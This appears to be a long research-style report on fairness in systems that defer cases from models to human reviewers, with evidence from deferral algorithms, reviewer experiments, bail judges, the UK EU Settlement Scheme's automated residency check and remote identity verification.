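Suppose that 75% of the experts are always right about group A and guess at random about group B, while the other 25% do the reverse. If the system picks one expert at random for each case, its accuracy is 87.5% for A and 62.5% for B. The system then uses that expert's answer as the label, so whichever expert it picks appears to be right and gains weight. For B's cases, it picks an expert who guesses three times as often as one who is always right. Each pick of an accurate expert raises B's accuracy by three times as much as each pick of a guessing expert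 lowers it, so the changes cancel on average. Keswani and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy gap between the groups, 25 points in this example, does not shrink however long training continues.

The proposed solution is to start with some outside information about which experts suit which cases, so that training can build on better labels. For example, a moderator who writes in a dialect might get more weight on posts in that dialect. In the example with 75% and 25%, giving unsuitable experts a fifth of the weight of suitable ones changes the starting accuracies to 96.9% and 81.3%, a gap of 15.6 points.

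In a simulation, 30 of the 40 experts were less accurate on the same dialect. A random committee was 66% accurate on one dialect and 87% on the other. When the system began with only two known suitable experts for each dialect, accuracy was 72% and 88%, so the gap fell from 21 points to 16. The gap narrowed further as the number of known suitable experts rose. Keswani and colleagues did not test the method with real experts because they found no public dataset with the necessary information about the labellers.

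### Making group error rates equal

Mozannar and colleagues describe a stricter approach, which requires the whole system to have the same error rate in every group:

P(final decision is wrong | in group g) = P(final decision is wrong | not in group g)

One method uses integer programming to search for the classifier and deferral rule that together make the fewest errors on the training data. Adding one equation makes the programme require equal error across groups. The method is limited to linear rules and becomes slow on large datasets, and the main experiments do not test the fairness constraint.

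In the first example in this section, requiring equal error would not help group B. B's accuracy cannot exceed 83%, so the system would have to reduce A's accuracy from 89% to 83%, for instance by no longer deferring A's hard cases. Six more people per 100 in A would then get wrong decisions. A minimax rule allows A to keep its 89%, because it only minimises the error of the worse-off group. Equal error can also hide different kinds of mistake. A system could wrongly refuse 10% of one group and wrongly approve 10% of the other, and their error rates would still be equal. Equalised odds would normally rule that out.

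Whichever standard an operator chooses, checking the model and the decision-maker separately is not enough, because a fair model and a fair person can form an unfair system (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024, *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*). Suppose each, deciding alone, would approve 50 of every 100 applicants in both groups. In group A, the model defers 50 applicants to the person, who approves 35, and the model approves 35 of the 50 it keeps. In group B, the model also defers 50, but the person and the model approve only 25 each. The system then approves 70% of A and 50% of B, because in A the 50 cases each decides are the ones they are more inclined to approve.

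Charusaie and Samadi derive the most accurate rule for a given limit on the difference in approval rates. For each applicant, the system compares three scores and takes the option with the highest:

- refuse: P(refusal is correct)
- approve: P(approval is correct) − k
- defer: P(the person is correct) − k × P(the person approves)

The adjustment k is positive for the group with too many approvals and negative for the other. For deferral, the adjustment is k multiplied by the probability that the human decision-maker would approve the applicant. The rule therefore requires estimates of how often the decision-maker approves such applicants, as well as how accurate those decisions are.

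On COMPAS, with real human assessments of 1,000 defendants, this method achieved smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than Madras and colleagues' method, but it was not necessarily more accurate when fairness was not a concern. A second test used census data and a simulated expert who was correct for 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people. The system kept differences in error rates within the chosen limits on new cases, and accuracy rose as the limits loosened.

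### Deferral without group labels for new cases

A hospital may not know a patient's ethnicity, or may not want software to use it. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate predictor for each patient group, using group labels only in training. For a new image, another network uses the image alone to set each predictor's weight and choose whether to involve a clinician. The system can also combine the clinician's answer with those of the predictors, so the result need not depend entirely on either. On several medical imaging datasets, Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, equity and clinicians' workload than methods that address fairness or human involvement separately.

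Other recent methods leave fairness to the operator. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proposes one with no explicit fairness constraint. It also warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could leak demographic information, a privacy problem that applies to unequal deferral in general. In the first example, the model defers 40% of group A's cases and none of group B's, so anyone who learns that an application went to a person also learns that the applicant belongs to group A.

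## How people decide the cases a model passes to them

Methods for learning to defer usually treat a reviewer's error rate as fixed. The simulated decision-makers in the previous section made the same mistakes whatever else was in the queue. In experiments, real people's accuracy changed with the mix of cases they received and with the information the system gave them about the deferral. In bail courts, only about one judge in ten improved on an algorithm by overruling it.

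### Models defer rare classes more often

A classifier that has seen few examples of a class tends to be unsure about it, so a confidence threshold defers many of that class's cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues measured this in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) for three deferral methods: a confidence threshold, a method that compares the model's confidence with predicted human error, and a system that learns to predict and defer together.

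In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38–48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was as common in the test images as in training, it still made up only about 12–16% of the deferred cases. Deferring a very rare class more often than others can therefore give the reviewer a more balanced mix of cases than the full set.

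A class can dominate the deferred cases if it is rare in the training data but common in use. The team simulated this by removing training examples of one class. In a dataset of galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred images rose from 53% to 91% with the ordinary threshold, and from 46% to 67% with the method that forecasts human error. In a dataset of tweets, the share reached about 90% with all three methods. A benefits office could have the same problem if it trained a model on records from before a rule change, when few applicants qualified.

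### The galaxy experiment

The team then tested how an uneven mix of deferred cases affects the people who review them. They recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" ones, which fade gradually from the centre, and "non-smooth" ones, which have visible structure such as spiral arms. Participants knew that a model had passed the images to them, but nobody told them the proportion of each type.

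Participants were randomly assigned to see equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, or 15 smooth and 135 non-smooth. All the images came from the same two pools, so the unequal sets did not contain harder images. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
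| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are derived from the others in their rows. People did worse on whichever class made up most of the images they were given. After adjustment for differences between participants and images, the odds of a right answer on a smooth galaxy were 2.2 times as high with an even mix as with a mostly smooth one. For non-smooth galaxies, the adjusted odds were 1.9 times as high with an even mix as with a mostly non-smooth one.

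A test for an overall effect of the class mix was not significant (p = 0.735), despite the drop from 75% to 65%, because it weights the two classes equally. People given an imbalanced set of images gained about as much on the rare class as they lost on the common one, but nine in ten images belonged to the common class, so the losses far outnumbered the gains.

Research on visual search predicts the opposite pattern. People who look for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a mammogram, tend to miss more of the rare items. Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect is a better explanation, in which students distrust a long run of identical answers in a multiple-choice exam and change some that were right. The figures in the table fit this. People whose pile was 90% smooth called only about 57% of the images smooth. They would have called 67% smooth if they had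 made errors at the same rates as the half-and-half group.

The team's other evidence for this explanation is weaker. In the lopsided piles, participants were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of the same answer than after a short one. But a long run in such a pile is usually of the common answer, so the switch is to the rare answer, which is wrong more often because the class is rare. Someone whose error rates stayed constant would therefore show a similar pattern. Fatigue probably didn't cause the main result, since accuracy stayed level over the 150 images.

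### A minority class is not a demographic group

The galaxy experiment concerned classes, which are correct answers such as "smooth" or "eligible", rather than demographic groups. The eligible applicants to a benefit scheme come from every demographic group, so the experiment provides no evidence that reviewers judge migrants or women less accurately when those groups make up most of the cases under review.

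The result would matter to a demographic group only if one answer were right for most of the deferred cases and reviewers expected a more even mix. Trained staff with case files would also have to react as online participants did to galaxies, and the people for whom the common answer is right would have to come disproportionately from one group.

Suppose all this holds for 1,000 deferred applications, 900 of them from eligible people. If reviewers made errors at the rates found for smooth galaxy images, they would wrongly refuse 252 of the 900 at the even-mix rate and 342 at the lopsided-mix rate. If four fifths of the eligible applicants belong to group B, 72 of the 90 extra refusals would go to members of B. If most of the deferred applicants were ineligible instead, the same bias would produce extra wrongful approvals.

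### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether knowing about the deferral affects reviewers' judgments. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Everyone judged 80 images that a model had deferred: 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

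Accuracy was 58.4% with no message, 61.9% with the notice alone, and about 59% with both the notice and the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort. The prediction reduced accuracy most when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong prediction without the notice were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People tended to find the same images hard as the model did, and were more likely to follow its prediction when they were unsure.

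The low scores also support the earlier warning about judging reviewers by their overall accuracy. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the project's images correctly. However, the experiment used different people and a selected set of images, and the model was right on exactly half of them.

Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other tasks, and a later study of clinicians supports that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They worked first without AI, then with a model that either showed all its predictions or withheld those likely to mislead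 and displayed a notice that it was deferring. The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatment but did not get it | Got treatment without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the unnecessary treatment that the model had caused, but did not reduce the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions for which the model did show a prediction.

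The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. If the effect is real, a group whose conditions a model often declines to assess could receive less treatment than it would without the model.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

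*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm gave the judges risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The algorithm never abstained, so this is not a deferral system, but the overrides show whether human judgement improved on the recommendations. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

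Some judges simply release more people than others, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Only released defendants can do either, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to people whom the judges detained but the algorithm would have released. The court assigned judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many people of the kind that stricter judges detained. The researchers extrapolated from the lenient judges' results to a release rate of 100%.

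An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones and had similar experience, demographics and politics, but were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference in their performance probably came from how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the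 stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money.

Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

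### The case for human review

The same study contains the best argument for keeping people involved. The stronger judges beat the algorithm by using facts it did not have, and they also tended to produce smaller racial gaps. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct. A judge who usually makes things worse by overruling a confident algorithm might still help with cases on which a model has no confident answer.

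Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The staff's decisions had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm's. In a summary for the research lab GroupLens (2022), the team describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

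People can also do well when a model chooses cases that suit them. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) used a model that estimated whether a person or the model was more likely to recognise the object in each distorted photograph. Their 196 participants were more accurate on the photographs it delegated than on a random selection, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Bondi and colleagues' model, by contrast, deferred images mainly because its own predictions were uncertain.

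Judges' discretion can also widen racial gaps. Albright found that judges varied in how far they followed recommendations for lenient bail. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

### When human review narrows a gap

Human review narrows the accuracy gap between groups if it raises accuracy more for the worse-off group. In the benefit scheme from the first section, an expert who was right on 85% of the declined cases cut the gap from 9 points to 6. If a lopsided set of cases lowered that expert's accuracy by 10 points, as it did with the galaxies, the improvement would disappear, because the expert would then be right on 75% of the declined cases, the same as the model.

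Reviewers generally need better information than the model has if they are to outperform it. A caseworker who can telephone an applicant may learn why two documents conflict, while one who only rereads the file may have no advantage over the model. The extra information has to be relevant, though, since the weaker bail judges had much the same reports as the stronger ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to disregard race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting monetary bail.

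Gathering facts takes time, but the bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges had generally made up their minds beforehand. Workload also matters. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a system in which a reviewer's expected accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so the model takes back some hard cases when the reviewer is tired. The proposal relies on a simulation of human performance. In a real service, people in a group with a high abstention rate would be especially likely to have their cases decided by overworked reviewers.

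Reviewers also need a representative mix of cases, or at least an accurate idea of the mix they have. An operator could add cases that the model would normally answer itself, but this creates a lot of extra work. Evening out a pile of 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones would take another 120 images. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the pile may be uneven, which takes almost no effort, but they haven't tested whether it works. Too strong a warning could cause the opposite problem and lead reviewers to overlook the rare cases.

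Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. The galaxy participants got no feedback and did not improve, and years of experience did not predict which judges would beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues recommend regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Judges who got only this feedback would learn about their mistaken releases but never about their mistaken detentions. A benefits office that told its staff only about wrongful approvals could likewise teach them to refuse more people, and most of those refusals would go to the group with the most cases under review.

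## The EU Settlement Scheme: applicants whom the automated check could not confirm

The EU Settlement Scheme allows EU citizens who lived in the UK before the end of 2020 to keep the right to live there after Brexit. It also covers some of their family members and citizens of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Most people had to apply by 30 June 2021. An automated check searches tax and benefit records for evidence that an applicant has lived in the UK, and applicants whose residence it cannot confirm have to prove it with documents. The Home Office, the ministry that runs the scheme, accepts that women and disabled people may be more likely to need documents, but it has not published the figures that would show how large the difference is.

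Successful applicants get one of two statuses. Settled status is permanent and usually requires five years of continuous residence. People with less than that generally get pre-settled status, which lasts five years.

### How the check counts months

The automated check matches applicants to records and counts months by fixed rules, without a trained model or a confidence score. It still raises the same question as selective prediction, because it settles some cases, leaves the rest to a slower process, and may settle a larger share for some groups than for others. The number of months it has to find is the equivalent of a confidence threshold.

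Applicants can choose to give their National Insurance number, which identifies them in tax and benefit records. According to *Briefing on Issues with the Automated Residency Checks*, which the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA) wrote for a parliamentary debate in 2019, the Home Office sends the number, with the applicant's names and date of birth, to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). If HMRC's records show less than five years of residence, the check continues with benefit records at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

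Some records count for more than others. The table combines ILPA's account with the Home Office's *Policy equality statement* (2020), an assessment of how the scheme affects different groups.

| Record | Residence it counts for |
|---|---|
| Payroll | Each month with a payment |
| Self-employed tax return | The whole tax year, if the applicant declares that they were resident |
| State Pension | Enough for settled status on its own |
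| Jobseeker's Allowance, Maternity Allowance | Every month of the claim |
| Universal Credit, Housing Benefit, Carer's Allowance, disability benefits | 12 months for each full year of the claim, but only the first month of an incomplete year |
| Child Benefit, Child Tax Credit, Working Tax Credit | Nothing |

Someone who receives Carer's Allowance for 11 months therefore gets credit for one month, while someone who receives Jobseeker's Allowance for the same period gets credit for all 11. ILPA suggests this is because jobseekers have to sign on every two weeks. It argues that the rule may discriminate against disabled people, whose benefits, for good reason, do not require regular signing on.

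Applicants do not need a record for every month. Under the original rules, an absence of up to six months in any 12 did not normally break continuous residence, so records covering six months in every 12 were enough.

### Pass, partial pass and fail

ILPA and Open Rights Group's *EU Settled Status Automated Data Checks* (2019) describes three possible results. What follows each of them, subject to checks on identity and criminal record, is roughly this:

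| Result | What the applicant does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pass: five years found | Confirms the result | Settled status |
| Partial pass: less than five years found | Accepts the result, or uploads documents for the missing periods | Settled status if the documents show five years, otherwise pre-settled status |
| Fail: no residence found | Uploads documents | Settled or pre-settled status, or refusal if the documents show neither |

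Pre-settled status should take only one document from the last six months, according to the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance on the check.

The automated check cannot refuse anyone, but a partial pass can still harm an eligible applicant in a less visible way. Someone who has lived in the UK for ten years but has only three years of records could accept the result and get pre-settled status instead of settled status. No caseworker would ask for more evidence, and the case would look like a success for the automated process.

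The guidance lists several reasons why the check may miss a resident. An employer may have spelled a name differently or failed to register the worker for tax. An applicant may have left out a maiden name. A self-employed person has no tax return yet for recent months. A Housing Benefit or Universal Credit claim does not count for people who were dependants on someone else's claim.

Applicants learn immediately which periods lack evidence, but the Home Office does not disclose the reasons, which it says could help identity thieves. ILPA objects that a matching error could give two people with the same history opposite results, and that neither could discover the error. Caseworkers cannot easily find it either, because they see only the months the check has confirmed and the Home Office does not keep the underlying data.

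### Who passes

The best official figure for the automated check's coverage comes from a public test in early 2019, which attracted about 200,000 applications. In that test, 88% of applicants gave a National Insurance number, and 73% of adults with completed cases did not have to provide further evidence of residence. The check's coverage was lower than 73%, because that figure includes people who already held permanent residence documents or indefinite leave. It presumably also includes people who accepted a partial pass.

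The Home Office has not published pass rates for the automated check by sex, age or nationality. Its user guide to the scheme's statistics lists breakdowns of applications and decisions by nationality, age group and region, but none by the result of the check. In August 2026 the Home Office added applicants' sex to its tables, which may help readers compare final decisions for men and women, but not how often the check confirmed them.

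Juverdeanu and Yong (2026), in *The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme*, describe asking the Home Office how many of the 7.9 million applications received by June 2024 had a footprint that the check could detect. The Home Office replied that its database did not hold that level of detail. In *A further inspection of the EU Settlement Scheme*, Neal (2022), the independent inspector of borders and immigration, found that the Home Office lacked the data to show that it had fully evaluated the scheme's actual impact on protected groups, so it could not be confident that any disadvantage was proportionate.

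Employment rates roughly indicate who is likely to have too few records. The Home Office put the rate among European citizens of working age in the UK at 82% overall and around 67% for those who are disabled. Juverdeanu and Yong cite 2022 gaps between men's and women's employment rates of 2 percentage points among migrants from the 14 older EU member states, 8 points among those from eight countries in central and eastern Europe, and 13 points among Romanians and Bulgarians. If the check misses women more often than men, the difference is probably larger for some nationalities than for others, which would not be visible in a single figure for each sex.

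Benefit records may not fill the gaps. Only 14% of unemployed EU migrants claimed unemployment benefits in 2022, compared with 31% of unemployed people born in the UK.

Being older could make an applicant more or less likely to pass the automated check. A State Pension is enough on its own to pass, so a retired person who worked in the UK for many years may pass more easily than a younger worker. But someone who moved to the UK after retiring may have no British pension or payroll records.

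### Child Benefit and care work

The check may disadvantage women for two reasons. Women are more likely to interrupt paid work to care for someone, which leaves gaps in their payroll records. They are also more likely to receive the three payments that the check ignores. A mother who spends three years at home with a child may have no payroll record for that time, and Child Benefit may be the only state payment in her name. If her partner works throughout those years, the check confirms his residence but not hers, even though they lived at the same address.

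Juverdeanu and Yong extend the argument to part-time work, which 37.4% of employed women in the UK did at the end of 2023, compared with 14% of employed men. This part of the argument is weaker because the check counts months with a payment, regardless of hours or earnings. A cleaner on a monthly payroll for eight hours a week gets the same credit as a full-time manager. The problem lies mainly with long breaks, unpaid care and work that employers do not report.

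The Home Office acknowledged in 2020 that leaving out the three payments could particularly disadvantage women, but said the payments were unreliable evidence of residence. For example, a parent can continue to claim Child Benefit after leaving the country, so counting it might give settled status to people who no longer live in the UK. Leaving the payments out reduces the risk of wrongful grants but creates extra paperwork for genuine residents.

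However, the Home Office had options besides counting every month of Child Benefit or none. It accepts that a new claim indicates lawful residence at the time, so it could have counted the first month, as it does for a short Universal Credit claim, although one month would not help much with a three-year gap. It could also have asked parents to declare that they had stayed in the UK, as it does with self-employed people, and this could have helped with a gap of that length.

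The check still appears to omit these payments. Juverdeanu and Yong treat the omission as current in their March 2026 article, and the Home Office did not mention adding the payments when it announced changes to the check the following month. The Home Office did make some allowances for women from early on. The check can search under maiden names if applicants provide them, and it counts Maternity Allowance for every month of a claim.

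### Documents, delays and paper forms

The Home Office's main reply to critics is that it does not refuse anyone on the automated check alone. Applicants can upload bank statements, council tax bills, or letters from doctors, schools or charities, and caseworkers are supposed to look for reasons to grant status.

That reply is accurate, but some people who fail the check may also struggle to provide documents. The Home Office recognises that some applicants have no paperwork in their own name, and that women in abusive or controlling relationships may be unable to get theirs. A woman whose partner holds the job, the tenancy and the bank account could fail the check and be unable to provide documents for the same reason.

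Neal found that many refusals followed unanswered requests for evidence of residence or family relationships, although applicants routinely got more chances to reply than the rules required. Refusals were rare at first, at 22,400 out of about 4.07 million completed applications by October 2020. By June 2026 there had been 841,000 out of 8.84 million, according to *EU Settlement Scheme Statistics* (2026), compiled by the3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in the UK. The later applications include more from people who missed the deadline and from family members who joined them, so the check may not have caused the increase.

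Waiting times have grown too. In the 2019 test, applicants usually got a decision within one to four days. According to the3million's figures from freedom of information requests, 58% of decisions up to June 2022 took less than a month, compared with 28% of those between July 2025 and March 2026. At the end of March 2026, more than 24,000 people had been waiting over six months and 14,889 over two years.

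Applications to move from pre-settled to settled status seem to account for few of the longest waits. Of the 66,853 people waiting for a decision on such an application, only 225 had waited more than a year. The figures do not separate applicants whom the check confirmed from those it did not, so nobody can calculate the average delay that a failed check causes.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, interviewed staff and sampled files for an inquiry into delays. The Home Office argues in its *Response to the Independent Monitoring Authority for the Citizens' Rights Agreements report* that the evidence dates largely from 2023 and 2024 and does not reflect how the scheme works now. It says a decision generally takes up to a month if it does not need more evidence or checks. That estimate is least likely to cover applicants whom the automated check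 cannot confirm.

A smaller group applies on paper. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found through a freedom of information request that paper applications failed more often than others, which disproportionately affected women, particularly those from Nigeria and Ghana. This is poor evidence about the automated check, because many people have to apply on paper when their claim depends on a special family situation, such as being the main carer of a British child. The Home Office does not run the check for these applicants, since tax records cannot show whether they meet the extra conditions. Their higher failure rate could reflect those conditions, the difficulty of proving them, or the way caseworkers assess the evidence.

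### Pre-settled status as the usual fallback

People who have lived in the UK for five years but cannot prove it usually get pre-settled status. They can stay and work, but they have to pass an additional test of their right to reside before they can get mainstream welfare benefits (the3million, 2026). A gap in someone's records could therefore make it harder to get benefits years later, if they lose a job or become ill.

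By October 2020, 55% of completed applications had led to settled status and 42% to pre-settled status. Before the launch, the Home Office had estimated that about 60% of the European citizens living in the UK had arrived before 2014 and another 10% had been born there, so around 70% might qualify for settled status. Some of the shortfall could be long-term residents who accepted pre-settled status when they qualified for settled status. It could equally come from recent arrivals, who had a strong reason to apply before the deadline. The published figures don't show how much each group contributed.

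Applicants can correct the mistake by applying again, free of charge. They used to be able to request an administrative review for £80, but the Home Office stopped accepting new requests in April 2024. It had promised decisions within 28 days, but almost 14,000 of about 27,000 reviews took two to three years, and it did not finish the last review until June 2026.

### Upgrades without an application

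In January 2025 the Home Office began running the automated check on people with pre-settled status without waiting for them to apply. Anyone it confirms gets settled status automatically, subject to a check for criminal conduct. The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) reports 87,000 such grants by the end of 2025.

On 9 April 2026 the Home Office simplified the test. The system now checks for at least 30 months of tax or benefit payments in the last 60, in any pattern. Anyone who met the old requirement of six months of records in every 12 over the same five years also passes the new test, because they have at least 30 months in total. The new test is easier to pass for people with one long gap. A mother with 20 months of payroll records, 20 months at home and another 20 months of work would not have passed the old test because of the gap, but her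 40 months of records are enough for the new one.

The change does not help someone with only 25 months of records, even if she never left the country. If benefits are still counted under the 2020 rules, an 11-month Universal Credit claim adds only one month to her total.

Automatic grants have not risen so far. The Home Office's *Immigration system statistics, year ending June 2026* reports 115,770 by the end of that month, including 11,950 between April and June, the first quarter of the new test. This was fewer than in the previous quarter, as the3million notes. The Home Office has not said how many people it considered, so the check's coverage is unknown for this use as well. A change in timing may explain part of the fall. The Home Office used to consider people about six months after extending their pre-settled status, and now does so about six weeks before it expires.

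Children, family members from outside Europe, and relatives who joined someone already in the UK cannot get an automatic upgrade, whatever their records show. At the end of March 2026, joining relatives alone held 275,370 of the roughly 1.3 million pre-settled statuses, or 21%.

### What a missing record can lead to now

The default for people whom the new check cannot confirm is mild. The Home Office extends their pre-settled status by five years, and they can still apply for settled status with documents. But since April 2026 a missing record can also expose them to a second check, which may end in the loss of their status. The Home Office (2026) explained the process in a letter to the3million in June:

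1. The system compares everyone whose status it has just extended with Home Office travel records and ranks them by how long they seem to have been abroad.
2. Caseworkers start with the longest absences and check each person against passenger data from travel companies.
3. If someone seems to have been away too long, the Home Office sends a notice that it is "minded to curtail" their status. They have 28 days to reply, and can ask for more time.
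4. The caseworker then grants settled status, leaves the pre-settled status in place, or cancels it. Cancellation has to be proportionate, and the person can appeal.

Cases stay on the list for six weeks. If no caseworker picks one up in that time, the person keeps the extended status.

The Home Office (2026) said in another letter that it does not make decisions based on travel data alone. Missing tax records alone are not enough either, since the process targets people who also seem to have spent very little time in the UK. A carer who has lived there throughout should be safe if her travel history is correct.

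The travel records may be wrong, for example because they include an applicant's departure but not her return. If she has 30 months of payslips, she gets settled status at the first check and the error never comes up. Without them, she depends on the travel records being right. In an invented example, the first check confirms 80% of men and 60% of women, and the travel records wrongly show a long absence for one person in 200 of either sex. Among 10,000 genuine residents of each sex, the second check would wrongly single out 10 men and 20 women. Women would face twice the risk, even though the travel records are equally accurate for both sexes, because the first check left twice as many women unconfirmed.

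The Home Office sends the warning to the email address and telephone number on the person's online account. These details may be years out of date, and someone who misses the warning loses the chance to explain the gap before the caseworker decides.

About 1.2 million people held pre-settled status at the end of June 2026, though some have left the UK. In August the Home Office said it had begun to cancel the status of people with excessive absences and would publish statistics as soon as possible. To show whether women are more likely to face the second check, those statistics would need to include a breakdown by sex and the number of people whom the tax and benefit check failed to confirm.

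## Online identity checks that fail more often for some groups

Many banks and public services ask people to prove their identity online before opening an account or claiming a benefit. Software compares a photograph of an identity document with a selfie and often searches official records, as in the EU Settlement Scheme. A US government study of five commercial systems found that the best rejected about one genuine person in ten and the worst more than half. One system rejected Black people and people with darker skin significantly more often than average. How much a rejection matters depends on what the service offers next. During the pandemic, the average wait for a video call with staff was about six minutes in one state and nearly ten hours in another.

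### How a genuine person can fail

An online identity check usually has four steps, and a genuine person can fail at any of them:

1. The person photographs a document, such as a driving licence, and software checks that it is readable and looks authentic.
2. The person takes a selfie, and a liveness check tests whether the camera is pointing at a live human being and not at a picture or recording.
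3. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document.
4. A records check compares the person's name, date of birth and other details with outside databases.

Some failures are wrong answers. For example, the software can report that two clear photographs of the same person don't match, or that a real licence is a forgery. Other failures are abstentions, as when glare hides the text on a licence and the software has nothing to compare.

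The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to US federal agencies, runs Login.gov, an identity service with more than 100 million user accounts. *Identity Verification* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how Login.gov used outside companies and state licence records to check each user's details. One company also checked whether the user's phone number was billed to them, so a person on a relative's phone contract could presumably fail.

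### Five systems and 3,991 people

To test whether such checks work equally well for everyone, GSA recruited volunteers from August 2023 to April 2024 and worked with researchers at Clarkson University. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the 3,991 people who completed every test. Each person used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five commercial systems, in random order. The researchers gave the systems animal names to conceal the vendors' identities.

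The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that a system rejected, whichever step caused the failure. The study compared this rate across 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, three by skin tone, three by age and two by gender. Testing 13 groups separately at the usual 5% level would often produce a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 49%. Fatima and colleagues therefore used a method called bootstrapping to set a single margin for each system:

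1. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Calculate how far each group's rejection rate in the new sample is from its rate in the real data.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and set the margin so that 97.5% of the recorded differences fall below it.

They called a system inequitable if any group's rate differed from the system's overall rate by more than the margin.

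| System | Overall false rejection rate | Range allowed for each group | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darker skin (both above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Marmot and Badger were equitable on every measure. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of attempts both by Black participants and by people who placed themselves in the darkest four of ten skin tones. Wombat's difference favoured one group. No system had an age group or a gender outside its range. Hedgehog also kept every group within its range, but it rejected more than half of all attempts.

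### Gaps that the test could miss

A test designed to avoid false alarms can miss real differences. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still passed. According to *Position* (2026), guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2025 set a stricter limit for biometric checks, under which no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Marmot's maximum for any group would then be 13.1%. This comparison is rough because the GSA study measured failures at every step, not just in face matching. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that NIST removed its drafts' mentions of equity from the final guidelines.

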